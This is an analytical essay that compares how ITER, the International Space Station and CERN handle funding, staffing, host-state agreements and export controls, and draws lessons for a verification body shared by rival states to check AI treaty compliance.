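Factories on two continents made the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, which have to fit together to within a few millimetres. Crews also have little room to correct a mistake during installation. When they lowered the seventh module in November 2026, the 1,400-tonne load had less than 5 centimetres of clearance on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

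The edges of the first Korean sectors deviated from the specified shape by more than the welding plan allowed, so engineers had to correct the surfaces before joining the sectors. South Korea had also supplied the thermal shield, a set of cooled panels that keeps heat away from the magnets, and workers had to replace its cooling pipes. Assembly of the vessel stopped during the repairs.

The ITER Organization, which all seven members fund, ran the repair campaign. The credit system gave it limited leverage over the supplier. An ordinary customer can withhold payment for a defective part or buy the next one elsewhere. The ITER Organization can withhold credit, but some faults appear only when one member's component has to fit another's, and by then it may already have granted much of the credit. It also cannot easily change suppliers when the supplier is a government with a seat on its council.

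In June 2024, Director-General Pietro Barabaschi presented the council with a new schedule. He said the old one had failed because of delays in assembly, difficulties in demonstrating nuclear safety and the need to repair critical components. The manufacturing faults were therefore one cause among several, and Barabaschi did not say how many months of delay each had caused. The council adopted the overall approach that November.

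ITER's members originally aimed to produce a first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion occurs, in 2018, and in 2016 they moved the date to 2025. The 2024 plan replaces that brief demonstration with a fuller research programme, which is due to fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 2035. Counting the delay as 17 years, from 2018 to 2035, somewhat overstates it, because the machine is now supposed to do more at the start.

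Nobody can give a reliable price for ITER as a whole, because each government pays its own manufacturers and need not tell the others what it spent. The best figures are European. The ITER Organization once reported that Europe estimated its own construction costs at €6.6 billion, and extrapolated a total of about €13 billion for all seven members by assuming that all the manufacturing took place in Europe. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that by October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put the cost of Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than the previous estimate. Inflation explains part of the growth from €6.6 billion, and the estimates may not cover the same years, but the increase is still very large.

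The auditors also warned that the new plan had increased the legal, technical and financial risks. Fusion for Energy acknowledged this but replied that some changes, such as lining the reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium, would save money or simplify the safety case, as reported in Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

ITER's members at least had a complete engineering design when they divided up the work, but rivals starting on an AI verifier would not have one. They could agree in advance on the value of a batch of logging devices, but this would be much harder for software whose design changed every few months, or for a security test that might take a week or a year. They could divide up the hardware as ITER's members did and pay for the software from a common budget.

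### The ISS: shares of a laboratory and services in exchange

Each of the space station's partners pays for developing, building and maintaining the modules it provides, and may not charge the others for developing them. In return for its contributions, it can use the station. The partners do not use a common unit of account, and under the memorandum between NASA and the Russian Space Agency, they also try to minimise "the exchange of funds".

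A laboratory in orbit needs electricity, cooling and a crew to run the experiments, and outside the Russian segment NASA supplies most of these. Canada supplies the robotic arms that move and service equipment. In exchange, the European Space Agency (ESA) gives NASA 46.7 per cent of the room for experiments in its laboratory and Canada 2.3 per cent, and keeps 51 per cent. Japan's laboratory is split the same way, with Japan keeping 51 per cent. NASA keeps 97.7 per cent of the room in its own laboratories and gives Canada 2.3 per cent.

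If the European laboratory had ten equal places for experiments, ESA would have about five, NASA between four and five, and Canada less than a quarter of one. So small a share of one laboratory would be of little use, so the memorandum gives Canada the "equivalent" of 2.3 per cent across the American, European and Japanese laboratories together.

Experiments also need electricity and astronauts' working time, which the partners divide separately after setting aside what the station needs to keep running. Outside the Russian segment, NASA receives 76.6 per cent, Japan 12.8 per cent, ESA 8.3 per cent and Canada 2.3 per cent. If the crew had 40 hours in a week for these partners' experiments, ESA would have about 3.3 of them, even though it controls half of its laboratory. ESA may use its hours anywhere on the station, and it can get more by trading with another partner or paying for them.

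The same four percentages determine how these partners share the common costs of running the station, such as mission control and the transport of crew and supplies. If their common costs came to $500 million in a year, ESA would owe 8.3 per cent, or $41.5 million. With NASA's agreement, ESA could work off that debt by flying cargo or raising the station's orbit, so that the money went to European manufacturers. The partners set the terms of each trade separately, which is flexible but leaves no public price for judging whether a trade was fair.

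Russia stands outside most of this system, so the two largest partners, NASA and the Russian agency, can keep their accounts mostly separate. Russia keeps all the space in its own laboratories and, apart from some agreed exchanges, all the power and other resources it produces. It is responsible for the common costs of supporting its own modules. The two agencies also provide each other with services, including electricity, and settle the compensation in separate arrangements.

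A partner that fails to do its share of the work faces a mild penalty. The other partners meet to discuss what to do, and they may reduce its right to use the station, but they would have to negotiate the reduction with that partner.

Barter of this kind works because the partners can divide the station's benefits, such as rack space and hours of astronaut time. A verifier's main product would be a finding about compliance, which cannot be divided this way. Rivals could share the verifier's computing time for research, but they would have to pay for most of the verifier without receiving a separate benefit.

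### Zarya: an American module built in Russia

The United States paid in cash for the station's first module, Zarya, which a Russian company built and a Russian rocket launched. The memorandum lists the module among NASA's contributions. Zarya was a self-sufficient spacecraft with its own engines, guidance, communications and power supply.

Russia launched Zarya in November 1998, five months after the target date in the memorandum. The service module, with living quarters and engines, was Russia's own contribution, and the Russian government had to fund it during a financial crisis. It flew in July 2000, about 19 months after its December 1998 due date. The comparison suggests a practical reason to pay a partner for a vital part when that partner has skilled engineers but an unreliable budget, though it covers only two modules, which differed in complexity as well as funding.

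Although NASA paid for the module, it still had to trust the Russian maker, whose guidance and control equipment would be at the core of a station where American astronauts lived. NASA could watch tests and review the design, and a failure would endanger both countries' crews. With a verifier, however, the maker might gain from a hidden fault that harmed only the buyer.

### CERN: cash from members, equipment from outsiders

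CERN's member states pay annual dues in cash, in proportion to their national incomes and whether or not their companies win contracts. CERN's own engineers choose the designs and order most of the parts for its accelerators. A manufacturer that delivers a bad magnet therefore has to answer to the customer paying for it, an arrangement that ITER's founders gave up.

Non-member countries do not owe these dues, but several supplied equipment for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's 27-kilometre particle accelerator. The United States and Japan provided magnets that focus the beams just before they collide. A Russian institute in Novosibirsk made magnets for the tunnels that carry particles into the main ring. CERN kept control of the overall design and paid for most of the machine from its own budget, so it depended on outsiders only for particular components.

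The experiments rely much more on contributions in kind. Universities and laboratories from dozens of countries, including many non-members, built the detectors that record the collisions, and each group took responsibility for certain parts. In return, their scientists could work on the data, but non-member governments still had no vote in CERN's council.

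## How posts are shared and whom the staff answer to

Most of the physicists who build CERN's detectors remain employed by their universities. ITER hires its own engineers and forbids them to take orders from any government. The ISS has no employees of its own, and the people who fly and control it work for their national agencies. The choice between these systems matters for an AI verifier because whoever controls an engineer's career is best placed to ask for a backdoor.

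### ITER's own staff

In the text published by the European Commission, Article 7 of the ITER agreement divides the staff into direct employees and secondees, who are on loan from their home institutions and stay on their payrolls. The director-general hires and supervises the staff, although the council appoints the most senior. Staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any government", and the members promise in return not to try to influence them.

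The director-general must choose people for their qualifications while "taking into account an adequate distribution of posts" in relation to what members contribute. This is weaker than a quota because it reserves no posts. Appointments last up to five years and can be renewed.

The ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026) shows how much members' shares of posts differ from their shares of contributions. The table compares its figures with the 2020 figures in the organization's annual report, and with the number of posts each member would have if posts were proportional to shares of the construction cost.

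| Member | Share of construction cost | Staff, end of 2020 | Staff, end of 2025 | Posts if proportional | Project associates, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (Euratom) | 45.5% | 678 | 684 | 496 | 25 |
| China | 9.1% | 89 | 100 | 99 | 15 |
| India | 9.1% | 28 | 19 | 99 | 152 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 35 | 58 | 99 | 5 |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 51 | 73 | 99 | 6 |
| Russia | 9.1% | 59 | 103 | 99 | 16 |
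| United States | 9.1% | 49 | 42 | 99 | 0 |
| Others | – | – | 13 | – | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 989 | 1,092 | 1,092 | 219 |

China and Russia have almost exactly the share of posts their contributions would justify, and Russia reached its share during the war in Ukraine. Europe has 188 posts more than its share. The United States has less than half of its share, and India has about a fifth of its own.

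Europe has a surplus because the site is in France and Europeans sent in about 63 per cent of the applications in 2025, which is also their share of the staff. ITER has tried to correct this by simplifying recruitment and improving benefits for expatriates, and 69 per cent of the 58 people who joined in 2025 came from outside the EU. But at 58 recruits a year, it would take more than three years to shift 188 posts, even if every newcomer were from another member and every leaver were European.

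Europe promised Japan extra posts in the deal over where to build ITER, but twenty years later Japan has 58 people there, well below even its ordinary share. A right to posts is of little use to a government whose engineers do not want to move to Provence for a five-year contract. The same reluctance may explain the American figure, particularly now that private fusion companies in the United States are hiring, though ITER's statistics are not enough to confirm this.

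India's staffing gap partly reflects who is counted. Besides its staff, ITER has 219 project associates, assigned by their home institutes for up to six years, and 152 of them are Indian. Counting both groups, India has 171 people at ITER, more than any member except Europe. But its direct employees leave quickly. Six left in 2025, compared with two from the much larger Russian group.

The associates have largely replaced secondees, of whom only five remained at the end of 2025. This matters for independence because Article 7 requires "the Staff", meaning direct employees and secondees, to refuse instructions from home, and ITER counts associates as neither. About one in six of the people working for the project therefore have no such duty under the treaty, though the agreements with their institutes may impose a similar one.

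### CERN's small staff and many visitors

CERN has roughly 2,700 staff, who run the accelerators, the computing and the site, and some 12,000 users, the visiting researchers who work on its experiments. CERN's founding Convention gives the staff the same exclusively international duties as ITER's staff. They answer to the director-general, whom the council can dismiss.

Users at CERN answer to several bodies at once. A professor from Bologna or Tokyo who works on a detector is employed by her university, which can call her home or dismiss her. CERN can withdraw her access to the site but cannot dismiss her. The collaboration that runs the experiment, a federation of institutes, decides which institutes may take part and what work they do. If she loses her university post, she usually loses her place at CERN too, unless another participating institute takes her on. A government can therefore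 remove its own scientists without asking CERN. CERN can also exclude a country's institutes without dismissing anybody, as it did with Russia's in 2024.

This is a cheap way to involve a great many people, and for a verifier it would suit attacking the system from outside. Researchers from both sides could search published code for flaws while their own universities paid them. It would suit the core work less well, because one government should not be able to recall an engineer overnight if that engineer maintains the verifier's signing keys.

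### The ISS: national crews under one commander

Under the memorandum between NASA and the Russian Space Agency, each side pays the salaries, medical expenses and living costs of the crew it provides. They train each other's crews free of charge. Russia posts liaison officers to NASA in Houston, and NASA posts its own to the Russian agency in Moscow. Russia may also send further representatives to NASA's headquarters in Washington. Experts from each partner help plan and run the whole station, concentrating on the modules their own agency supplied.

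When the station had a crew of three, NASA and Russia were each entitled to half of the places, averaged over time. For a crew of seven, Russia has three places and the other partners share four. They divide those four in proportion to their shares of the station's electricity, which gives NASA about three places, Japan half a place, Europe a third and Canada less than a tenth. Canada is therefore due one place in roughly every eleven crews. Crew time is split the same way, so Russia has the working hours of three people for its own modules and the other partners have the hours of four.

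The present crew fits the rule exactly. It has three Americans, three Russians and one Canadian, according to Τσαϊλάρη (2026), in *Διεθνής Διαστημικός Σταθμός*. They travelled in mixed groups. One American arrived with two Russians in July, according to Taveau (2026), in *NASA Astronaut Anil Menon, Crewmates Arrive at Space Station*. The other four, including a Russian, came on an American spacecraft in the autumn. Mixing the crews means that if either country has to ground its spacecraft, both still have someone aboard who knows their own equipment.

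The crew aboard the International Space Station follows one timetable under one commander, who enforces safety and security rules on behalf of all the partners. On 4 October 2026 an American, Jessica Meir, handed command to a Russian, Pyotr Dubrov, according to NASA's *Expedition 75 Welcomes Crew-13 and Preps for Crew-12 Departure* (2026). Dubrov, an employee of the Russian space agency, now directs three Americans but has no say over their pay or their next job.

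Each agency proposes its own candidates. A joint panel then decides by consensus whether they meet the common standards, and later whether they are ready to fly, so one partner can hold up another's astronaut. Each agency decides whether to dismiss its own astronauts. In December 2025 Moscow replaced Oleg Artemyev, a veteran cosmonaut due to fly on an American spacecraft built by SpaceX, after he allegedly photographed restricted material at the company (Brezar, 2025, *Russia replaces cosmonaut after alleged security breach at SpaceX facility*). The allegation came from The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Roscosmos said only that he had moved to another job, and The Moscow Times (2025) noted that neither NASA nor SpaceX had commented.

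If the allegation is true, the system worked in one sense, since another Russian took the man's seat on the next crew. But no joint body published any finding, and outsiders still cannot tell whether he did what was alleged or, if he did, whether he was instructed to. Space agencies can tolerate that uncertainty, but two states sharing a verifier could not, because each would need to know what a suspected engineer had touched and whether anyone had sent him.

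### What protects an employee from their own government

ITER's ban on instructions closely follows Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, and the UN has had much longer to learn how well such a ban works.

The first serious test involved the United States. In 1952 and 1953 the UN's Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, dismissed American employees who had refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about communist links. The UN's administrative tribunal ruled in favor of 11 of them, and they received compensation. The US government meanwhile began loyalty checks on Americans who applied for UN posts and continued them for decades.

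Thirty years later the pressure fell on Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet employee on secondment to the UN in New York. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet government service. The UN barred him from its premises and let his contract run out that December, although his superiors had recommended keeping him. He had no firm claim to stay once he had broken with the government that lent him, and the tribunal ruled against him. In 1987 the International Court of Justice found no legal error that would overturn the tribunal's judgment.

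High office does not protect staff from their home governments either. Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol, the international police organisation based in Lyon, while also serving as a Chinese vice-minister. He flew home in September 2018 and disappeared. Interpol received his resignation within two weeks, and in 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for bribery. His wife, who had stayed in France, called the case political. Whether or not he took bribes, Interpol could do nothing for him once he was in China.

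In each case the organisation could at best protect the employee's contract. ITER and CERN staff can take employment disputes to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which can award them money. The tribunal has no power over a ministry that blocks a promotion at home, questions an employee's parents or refuses to renew a passport. About 78 per cent of ITER's staff have at least one dependent child, so for most of them such pressure could also harm their families.

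The contract is also less secure than it looks. In June 2026 ITER's council told the director-general to cut staff because it expected cash income to fall short by about €170 million a year, roughly a fifth of the total. The fullest account is a protest letter from trade unions representing European Commission staff, Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026). According to the letter, the council first cut the notice period from six months to four and maximum severance pay from twelve months' salary to eight, and applied these terms to existing contracts, some of which ran to 2030. Management planned to cut between 6 and 8 per cent of posts (about 65 to 87 people), and the first compulsory departures took effect on 30 November.

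The unions are a party to the dispute, and elsewhere in the letter they give different figures for the notice period. The ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), a press release issued after the same session, reports good progress and does not mention the cuts. Even setting aside the unions' view, changing the staff rules requires unanimity, so all seven governments, including those whose missing payments had caused the shortfall, agreed to make their supposedly independent employees easier to dismiss. An engineer who knows her post may be cut at four months' notice will try to stay on good terms with her ministry at home.

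ITER has survived this weakness because a disloyal engineer there can do only limited harm, such as passing on a design or favouring a supplier from his own country. An engineer who hid a backdoor in a verifier might do more harm by making it report that his government was complying with a treaty it had broken.

### Quotas or merit

The case for choosing staff purely on merit is that few engineers anywhere can find a hidden function in a chip or a trained model, and a national quota would sometimes exclude the best of them. A quota also makes it easier for governments to choose the candidates, and they tend to choose people they can rely on. Western suspicions that Soviet staff at IIASA were spying show how quickly such appointees become a problem, whether or not the suspicions are fair.

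Hiring on merit alone, however, could leave one rival with too few staff to check the verifier. If the verifier had a staff of 50 and one rival's share was as low as the American share at ITER, that rival would have two people there. Two people cannot follow all of the chips, firmware, training data and testing. Their government would have to trust most of the verifier without checking it, which would defeat the purpose of building it jointly. Informed insiders matter more at a verifier than at ITER or on the space station, so some form of quota is preferable on balance.

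Each side needs a minimum number of competent people in every team that could hide something, which matters much more than its overall share of the posts. The ISS offers a reasonable way to fill these places, in which each side would nominate its own candidates and a joint panel would test their competence. The panel would need a deadline and a narrow list of grounds for refusal. Otherwise, under a consensus rule, either side could keep out the other's best engineers.

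ITER's rules leave one conflict unresolved. An insider can reassure a government only by telling it what she has seen, but an international employee is supposed to be loyal to the organisation. One answer is to separate the job of writing the verifier's code from the job of inspecting it. Engineers who write the code could hold long international contracts, with a right to settle in the host country afterwards, so that they could safely refuse an improper request. Inspectors who read the code could remain openly on their governments' payrolls, like the liaison officers in Houston and Moscow, and have no power to change it. Each government would then hear from people it trusted, and recalling an inspector would not give it any control over the verifier.

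## Host states: siting, immunities and leverage

An organisation that runs a shared facility depends on its host state, which controls the border, the roads, the electricity and the police. Its engineers may have to refuse requests from their own governments, so they need the host to let them stay. The organisation and the host settle premises, taxes, entry and legal status in a treaty called a headquarters agreement.

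### What a headquarters agreement grants

Euratom signed the ITER agreement for Europe and became the "Host Party". France, the "Host State", is not a party to the agreement, so the ITER Organization needed a separate treaty with the French government. They signed it in November 2007, and the text is in the Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008).

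Under this treaty, French officials generally need the director-general's consent to enter ITER's buildings, and they may not search its archives or censor its official messages. ITER, its property and its staff are immune from national courts and authorities, with narrow exceptions for cases such as a crash involving one of its vehicles or the enforcement of an arbitration award. ITER pays no direct taxes and imports equipment free of duty. Its foreign staff need no work or residence permit, only a special identity card from the French authorities. In an international crisis, they and their families get the same help returning home as diplomats do.

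For most staff, immunity from lawsuits covers only what they do at work. An engineer in France is immune from suits over her design decisions, for example, but not from a neighbour's suit over a car accident. Contractors still need a remedy when an organisation doesn't pay a bill, and arbitration usually provides it. In *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (vLex), a Swiss case brought by a building consortium, the court reasoned that organisations normally undertake to provide such a remedy in return for their immunity.

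ITER also needs protection on the territory of its other members, and that protection is weakest in the United States. The six members other than the United States signed a treaty on ITER's immunities, but the European Commission recorded that the United States would grant them through its own International Organizations Immunities Act. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the International Finance Corporation, that this act gives organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover most commercial dealings. The president can also reduce or withdraw an organisation's immunity under the act by order. A verifier with property or contracts in both rival countries would need immunity by treaty in both.

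### What the host keeps

French nuclear inspectors visit ITER between five and ten times a year, sometimes unannounced, and the headquarters agreement treats the director-general as having consented to the visits in advance. If they find a fault, they may return until both sides agree that ITER has corrected it. Under an annex, if ITER breaks French safety rules and the two sides find no solution by a deadline, France may impose interim measures and, in an emergency, suspend the plant's operation. If the danger is serious and imminent, France need not wait for the deadline. ITER can demand arbitration, but the agreement does not suspend the French order in the meantime.

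Switzerland's agreement with CERN, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), has a broader security exception. Switzerland may take any useful precaution for its own security, and its government judges when that is necessary. The government must then contact CERN as soon as circumstances permit to agree on ways to protect the laboratory's interests. If talks on revising the agreement fail, either side can end it with two years' notice. ITER's headquarters agreement, by contrast, lasts as long as the ITER agreement itself.

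A security exception does little harm to a physics laboratory that publishes its results. But a verifier would hold records of other states' most sensitive computing, and the host's security service could easily argue that those records, or the people handling them, affect national security.

### Two hosts at CERN

CERN's site was originally in Switzerland and has extended into France since 1965. Each country's law applies on its own side of the border, under the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965). In urgent cases, either country's police may cross the border inside the site to pursue an offence and make an arrest, but they must hand the suspect to the other country's police. Unless both governments agree, CERN may not build above ground within 10 metres of a marked stretch of the border on the French side or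 2 metres on the Swiss side.

France and Switzerland took decades to sort out how their laws apply to CERN's shared site. A company whose workers served both sides came under French and Swiss labour law at once, which a bill before the Assemblée nationale described as a source of confusion and legal insecurity. Since 2014, each contract has followed the pay, hours and safety rules of the country where most of the work is likely to take place. The two countries had no common legal basis for overseeing radiation safety until they signed an agreement with CERN in 2010, according to *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), a press release from the French nuclear safety authority, ASN.

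CERN normally commands emergency operations on its own site. Under the *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016), a treaty in the United Nations' collection, France or Switzerland takes command if it considers that the emergency endangers its security. The main accelerator runs under both countries and either one could stop it, so having two hosts does not make CERN less dependent on either.

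### Cadarache or Rokkasho

Europe and Japan valued hosting ITER enough to compete for it for 18 months. Europe offered Cadarache in France, the continent's largest energy research centre, and Japan offered Rokkasho, an industrial site in the far north of its main island with a long record of nuclear work. According to NS Energy, Canada was also a candidate until December 2003, when it withdrew after Europe and Japan both raised their bids to more than €3 billion. Europe also had to choose between French and Spanish sites, and promised Spain administrative offices if the reactor went to France.

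China and Russia supported Cadarache, in France, as the site for the ITER fusion reactor, while the United States and South Korea supported Rokkasho, in Japan. Both sites had passed the technical evaluation, as Physics Today's *ITER Impasse Illustrates Challenge of Site Selection* (2004) noted, so the choice could not be made on engineering grounds. The United States first publicly backed Japan on 9 January 2004 and called its site superior, according to AFP's *US backs Japanese site to host nuclear fusion project* (2004). Some French leaders thought the United States was punishing France for opposing the Iraq war, Le Monde (2004) reported, and Japan had just agreed to send soldiers to Iraq. Their suspicion is not evidence of the American motive, but it shows how quickly the choice of site became part of a larger quarrel.

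Negotiators then began to design the Broader Approach, a set of fusion projects to compensate whichever side did not host the reactor. Europe also increased the pressure in November 2004, when its ministers approved building at Cadarache with whichever partners would join, although they still preferred an agreement among all six, according to Physics Today's *Barring ITER Site Consensus, Europe Will Forge Ahead* (2005).

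The Ministerial Meeting for ITER's *Joint Paper* (2005), dated 5 May, sets out the terms and refers only to a "Host" and a "non-Host". Europe and Japan thus settled what the loser would receive before formally naming it. This gave both a reason to make the consolation fair, though Japan may already have expected to yield. Japan yielded in Moscow on 28 June. Yasuo Shimomura, who led ITER's international team, told Physics Today that Japan wanted to promote ITER and that more delay would have done serious harm.

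Besides the posts and money usually mentioned, Japan received a 20 per cent share of production contracts, half of it paid for by Europe, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Site agreed on for the ITER international fusion device*. Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France* reported that Japan was also given a promise about the demonstration reactor that would follow ITER.

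| What Europe promised Japan in 2005 | What Japan has received |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent of all ITER staff | 58 of 1,092 posts at the end of 2025, or about 5 per cent |
| 20 per cent of production contracts | 20 per cent of all in-kind credit by the end of 2024 |
| Support for a Japanese director-general | Kaname Ikeda, nominated in November 2005; his successor was also Japanese |
| €339 million for joint research in Japan, matched by Japan | A smaller fusion machine at Naka, which produced its first plasma in 2023; computing and materials research at Rokkasho |
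| A significant number of council meetings in Japan | A treaty that makes France the usual meeting place |
| Support for Japan as the site of a joint demonstration reactor | No agreement to build one |

A 20 per cent share of today's staff would be 218 people, so the promises Europe could keep by spending money have held up better than the promise of posts. The Naka machine may be the best part of the bargain, because Japan has had a working device there since 2023 while ITER is still under construction. A rival that gives up the site of a verifier should likewise ask for something it can keep on its own territory, such as a second laboratory, and rely less on a promised share of posts.

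### What France and Euratom hold over ITER

Four articles of the ITER agreement, published by the European Commission, define most of the host's position. Article 11 makes Euratom responsible for site support, which it provides through a French agency. Europe supplies the land for free, adapts the road from the port near Marseille for the heaviest loads, and runs an international school for the children of staff. It must also provide electrical connections that can carry 120 megawatts continuously and pulses of up to 500 megawatts, and enough cooling water to remove an average of 450 megawatts of heat. If the host were slow to provide any of this, ITER could not easily get it elsewhere.

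Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires ITER to obey French law only in listed fields, such as nuclear safety, workplace health, licensing, environmental protection and security against malicious acts. France can therefore enforce the rules that protect people living nearby, but the article gives it no general power to regulate ITER's research.

Under Article 16 of the ITER Agreement, the ITER Organization has up to five years after its last experiments to make the reactor safe. It then hands the plant over to France, with a fund that the members have built up for dismantling it. The headquarters agreement sets out who pays if the fund is too small. The ITER Organization covers cost increases caused by changes to its own design, programme or schedule, and France covers those caused by new French laws or higher prices for storing waste. France must use what it receives for peaceful purposes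 only and report to the members on the dismantling.

The handover may come before the research programme is finished. The ITER agreement entered into force in October 2007 for 35 years and reserves the last five for shutting the plant down. Experiments would therefore have to stop in 2037, two years after ITER is due to fuse deuterium nuclei. The council can extend the agreement by up to ten years if it decides at least six years before expiry. The vote must be unanimous, so any member, including Euratom, could block the extension.

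Under Article 26 of the ITER Agreement, every member except Euratom, the host, has been free to give notice of withdrawal since 2017. A member that leaves must still pay its share of construction and, if it leaves during operation, its share of dismantling. Euratom can't leave, which protects the other members from a host that takes their equipment and shuts them out. It also weakens Europe in negotiations, because the other members know Europe will be left with a radioactive building whatever they do.

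### How the French regulator stopped assembly in 2022

In January 2022, France's nuclear regulator, then called ASN, showed how much power Article 14 gives the host. ITER's licence barred crews from welding the vacuum vessel together, an irreversible step, until ASN approved it. ASN refused because it found ITER's evidence insufficient.

The French nuclear regulator had three concerns. ITER had not shown that its shielding would sufficiently limit people's exposure to radiation. More shielding would make the reactor building heavier, so ITER also had to show that the foundations could bear the load. Finally, the misshapen edges of the first vessel sectors cast doubt on the planned welds.

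ASN withheld a permission and did not use the emergency power in the headquarters agreement, though many reports described this as an order to halt assembly. Crews still lowered a first module into the reactor pit that May, but they could not weld it to a neighbouring module, and in 2023 they lifted it out for repair.

ITER resolved the matter by repairing the sectors, revising the shielding and adopting a plan to demonstrate safety in stages as the machine becomes more radioactive. Assembly in the pit resumed in April 2025.

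I have found no sign that politics influenced ASN.

The faults were real, but a verifier's members would find it harder to judge a similar decision. If a host's inspectors closed the building a week before a finding against the host's ally, outsiders could not easily tell whether the inspectors had found a fire risk or were following government instructions.

### Visas, courts, customs and electricity

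Other hosts have used their ordinary powers for openly political ends. In 1947 the United States promised to let people travel to the United Nations in New York whatever its relations with their governments. But in November 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 it refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and other officials, and Abbas spoke by video. Switzerland has made CERN a similar promise for member states' representatives. An assembly can move its meeting or hear a speaker by video, but an engineer who has to inspect a chip must be in the same building as the chip.

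In 1988 the US government went to court to close the PLO's observer mission to the UN under a new anti-terrorism law. A federal judge in New York ruled that Congress had not clearly overridden the UN's headquarters agreement, so the mission stayed open. The host's court protected the UN's arrangements from the host's government, though a more explicit law might have led to a different result.

Israel's dispute with UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, involved the agency's imports and utilities. Early in 2024, a large shipment of flour for the agency was stuck in the port of Ashdod after a contractor said Israeli customs had told it not to handle UNRWA's goods. In December 2025, Israel's parliament passed a law to cut off electricity and water to the premises of the agency, whose employees Israel had accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of October 2023. An aid agency in a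 war is an extreme case, but a data centre would be even more vulnerable to a power cut than an office.

### The space station has no host

The International Space Station is not supplied by any state's grid, and no state's police can enter it, but under the partners' agreement, published by the Government of Canada, each partner can prosecute its own nationals anywhere on board. If a Russian damaged an American module, the United States could ask for consultations. It could then prosecute him itself if, within 90 days, Russia either consented or failed to give an assurance that it would refer the case to its own prosecutors.

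NASA controls its part of the International Space Station from Houston, and Russia controls its own from a centre outside Moscow. The agreement requires each to provide a main communications network. During hurricanes in 2002 and 2005, Houston handed control to the Russian centre. In July 2023, a power failure in Houston cut NASA's link to the station, and flight controllers used the Russian system to tell the crew what had happened.

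Having control centres in both Houston and Moscow protects the International Space Station from failures on the ground, but neither centre can replace the other for long. Houston manages the gyroscopes that normally keep the station pointing in the right direction, and Moscow commands the Russian engines. The partners also host one another's staff on Earth, where their promises to ease entry and customs are subject to national law. Russia depends on Kazakhstan to host its crew launches at Baikonur. In March 2023, Kazakh authorities froze property belonging to the Russian company that runs the launch sites, in a dispute over debt.

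### Where a verifier could stand

Putting the verifier on one rival's territory would be simplest, but it is probably the worst choice. A headquarters agreement can forbid open searches, but it can't stop the host's intelligence service from trying to tamper with equipment or recruit cleaning staff. Such interference, like a disloyal engineer, could do far more harm at a verifier than at ITER.

A neutral host is better than either rival, since neither rival would then control the police, the courts or the power supply. Jordan is the neutral host for SESAME's members. A capable host can also protect the organization it hosts. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, and expelled them.

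A neutral host can still be dishonest. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about this since 1993. The buyers had trusted the machines partly because they were Swiss. Rivals would therefore have to inspect a verifier in Geneva as closely as one in Virginia or Shanghai. They would also need a plan for moving it. The Moscow science centre moved to Kazakhstan, but it was an office that awarded grants, and a computing facility full of sealed equipment would be much harder to move.

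A second possibility is to run identical copies of the verifier in both rival countries and compare their results, as inspectors could do with duplicate logging devices. A mismatch would not show which copy was at fault, though a third copy in a neutral country could help the two governments find out. Secrecy is a greater difficulty, because both copies would need to check the same logs, so records from American data centres would have to be held in China and Chinese records in the United States.

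If the verifier had no single site, it would run inside each data centre and send out only its results, so the raw records would never cross a border. But each state would then host the equipment that checks it. A state could delay an inspector's visa, hold a replacement part at customs or blame a missing report on a power failure. The agreement would have to allow a fixed number of days for repairs, then treat any unexplained gap in reporting as a breach in itself.

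Dividing the work could avoid the worst of these risks. Engineers from both sides could build and test the verifier in a neutral country, where it would hold no secret records. Copies installed in the data centres could then do the checking and send short results to two neutral countries, so that no single host could suppress them. This would cost more than doing everything in one building, and the devices would still need protection against tampering by the states where they are installed.

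The neutral hosts' agreements should copy ITER's closed list of applicable laws and its ban on withdrawal by the host, but leave out the broad security exception that Switzerland kept at CERN. If a host insisted on a right of emergency entry, the agreement could require that an inspector from each rival accompany the host's officials, or at least that both rivals receive a complete recording of the visit.

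## Export controls and limits on sharing technical information

A neutral host can keep either rival's police out of a verifier's laboratory, but it cannot decide what an American engineer may tell a Chinese colleague inside. That depends on export controls, which are national laws that require permission to send listed goods, software or technical data to foreigners. The ISS and ITER agreements both leave these laws intact. Article 19 of the ISS agreement, in the text from the Government of Canada, does not require a state to transfer anything "in contravention of its national laws or regulations". Article 20 of the ITER agreement, in the European Commission's text, has a similar exemption for material, equipment and technology.

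Both clauses also cover laws passed after the governments signed. A legislature can therefore reduce its government's obligations to the other partners by passing a new law, and those partners have no vote on it. Without such a clause, though, the United States would have had to choose between the space station and its arms-export rules.

### What the space station's partners must share

Within those legal limits, the partners must transfer the technical data and goods that both sender and receiver consider necessary for their agencies' agreed work. They normally share data on interfaces, integration and safety without further restriction. An interface is a place where two partners' equipment meets, such as a hatch or a power connector, and integration means making the parts work together.

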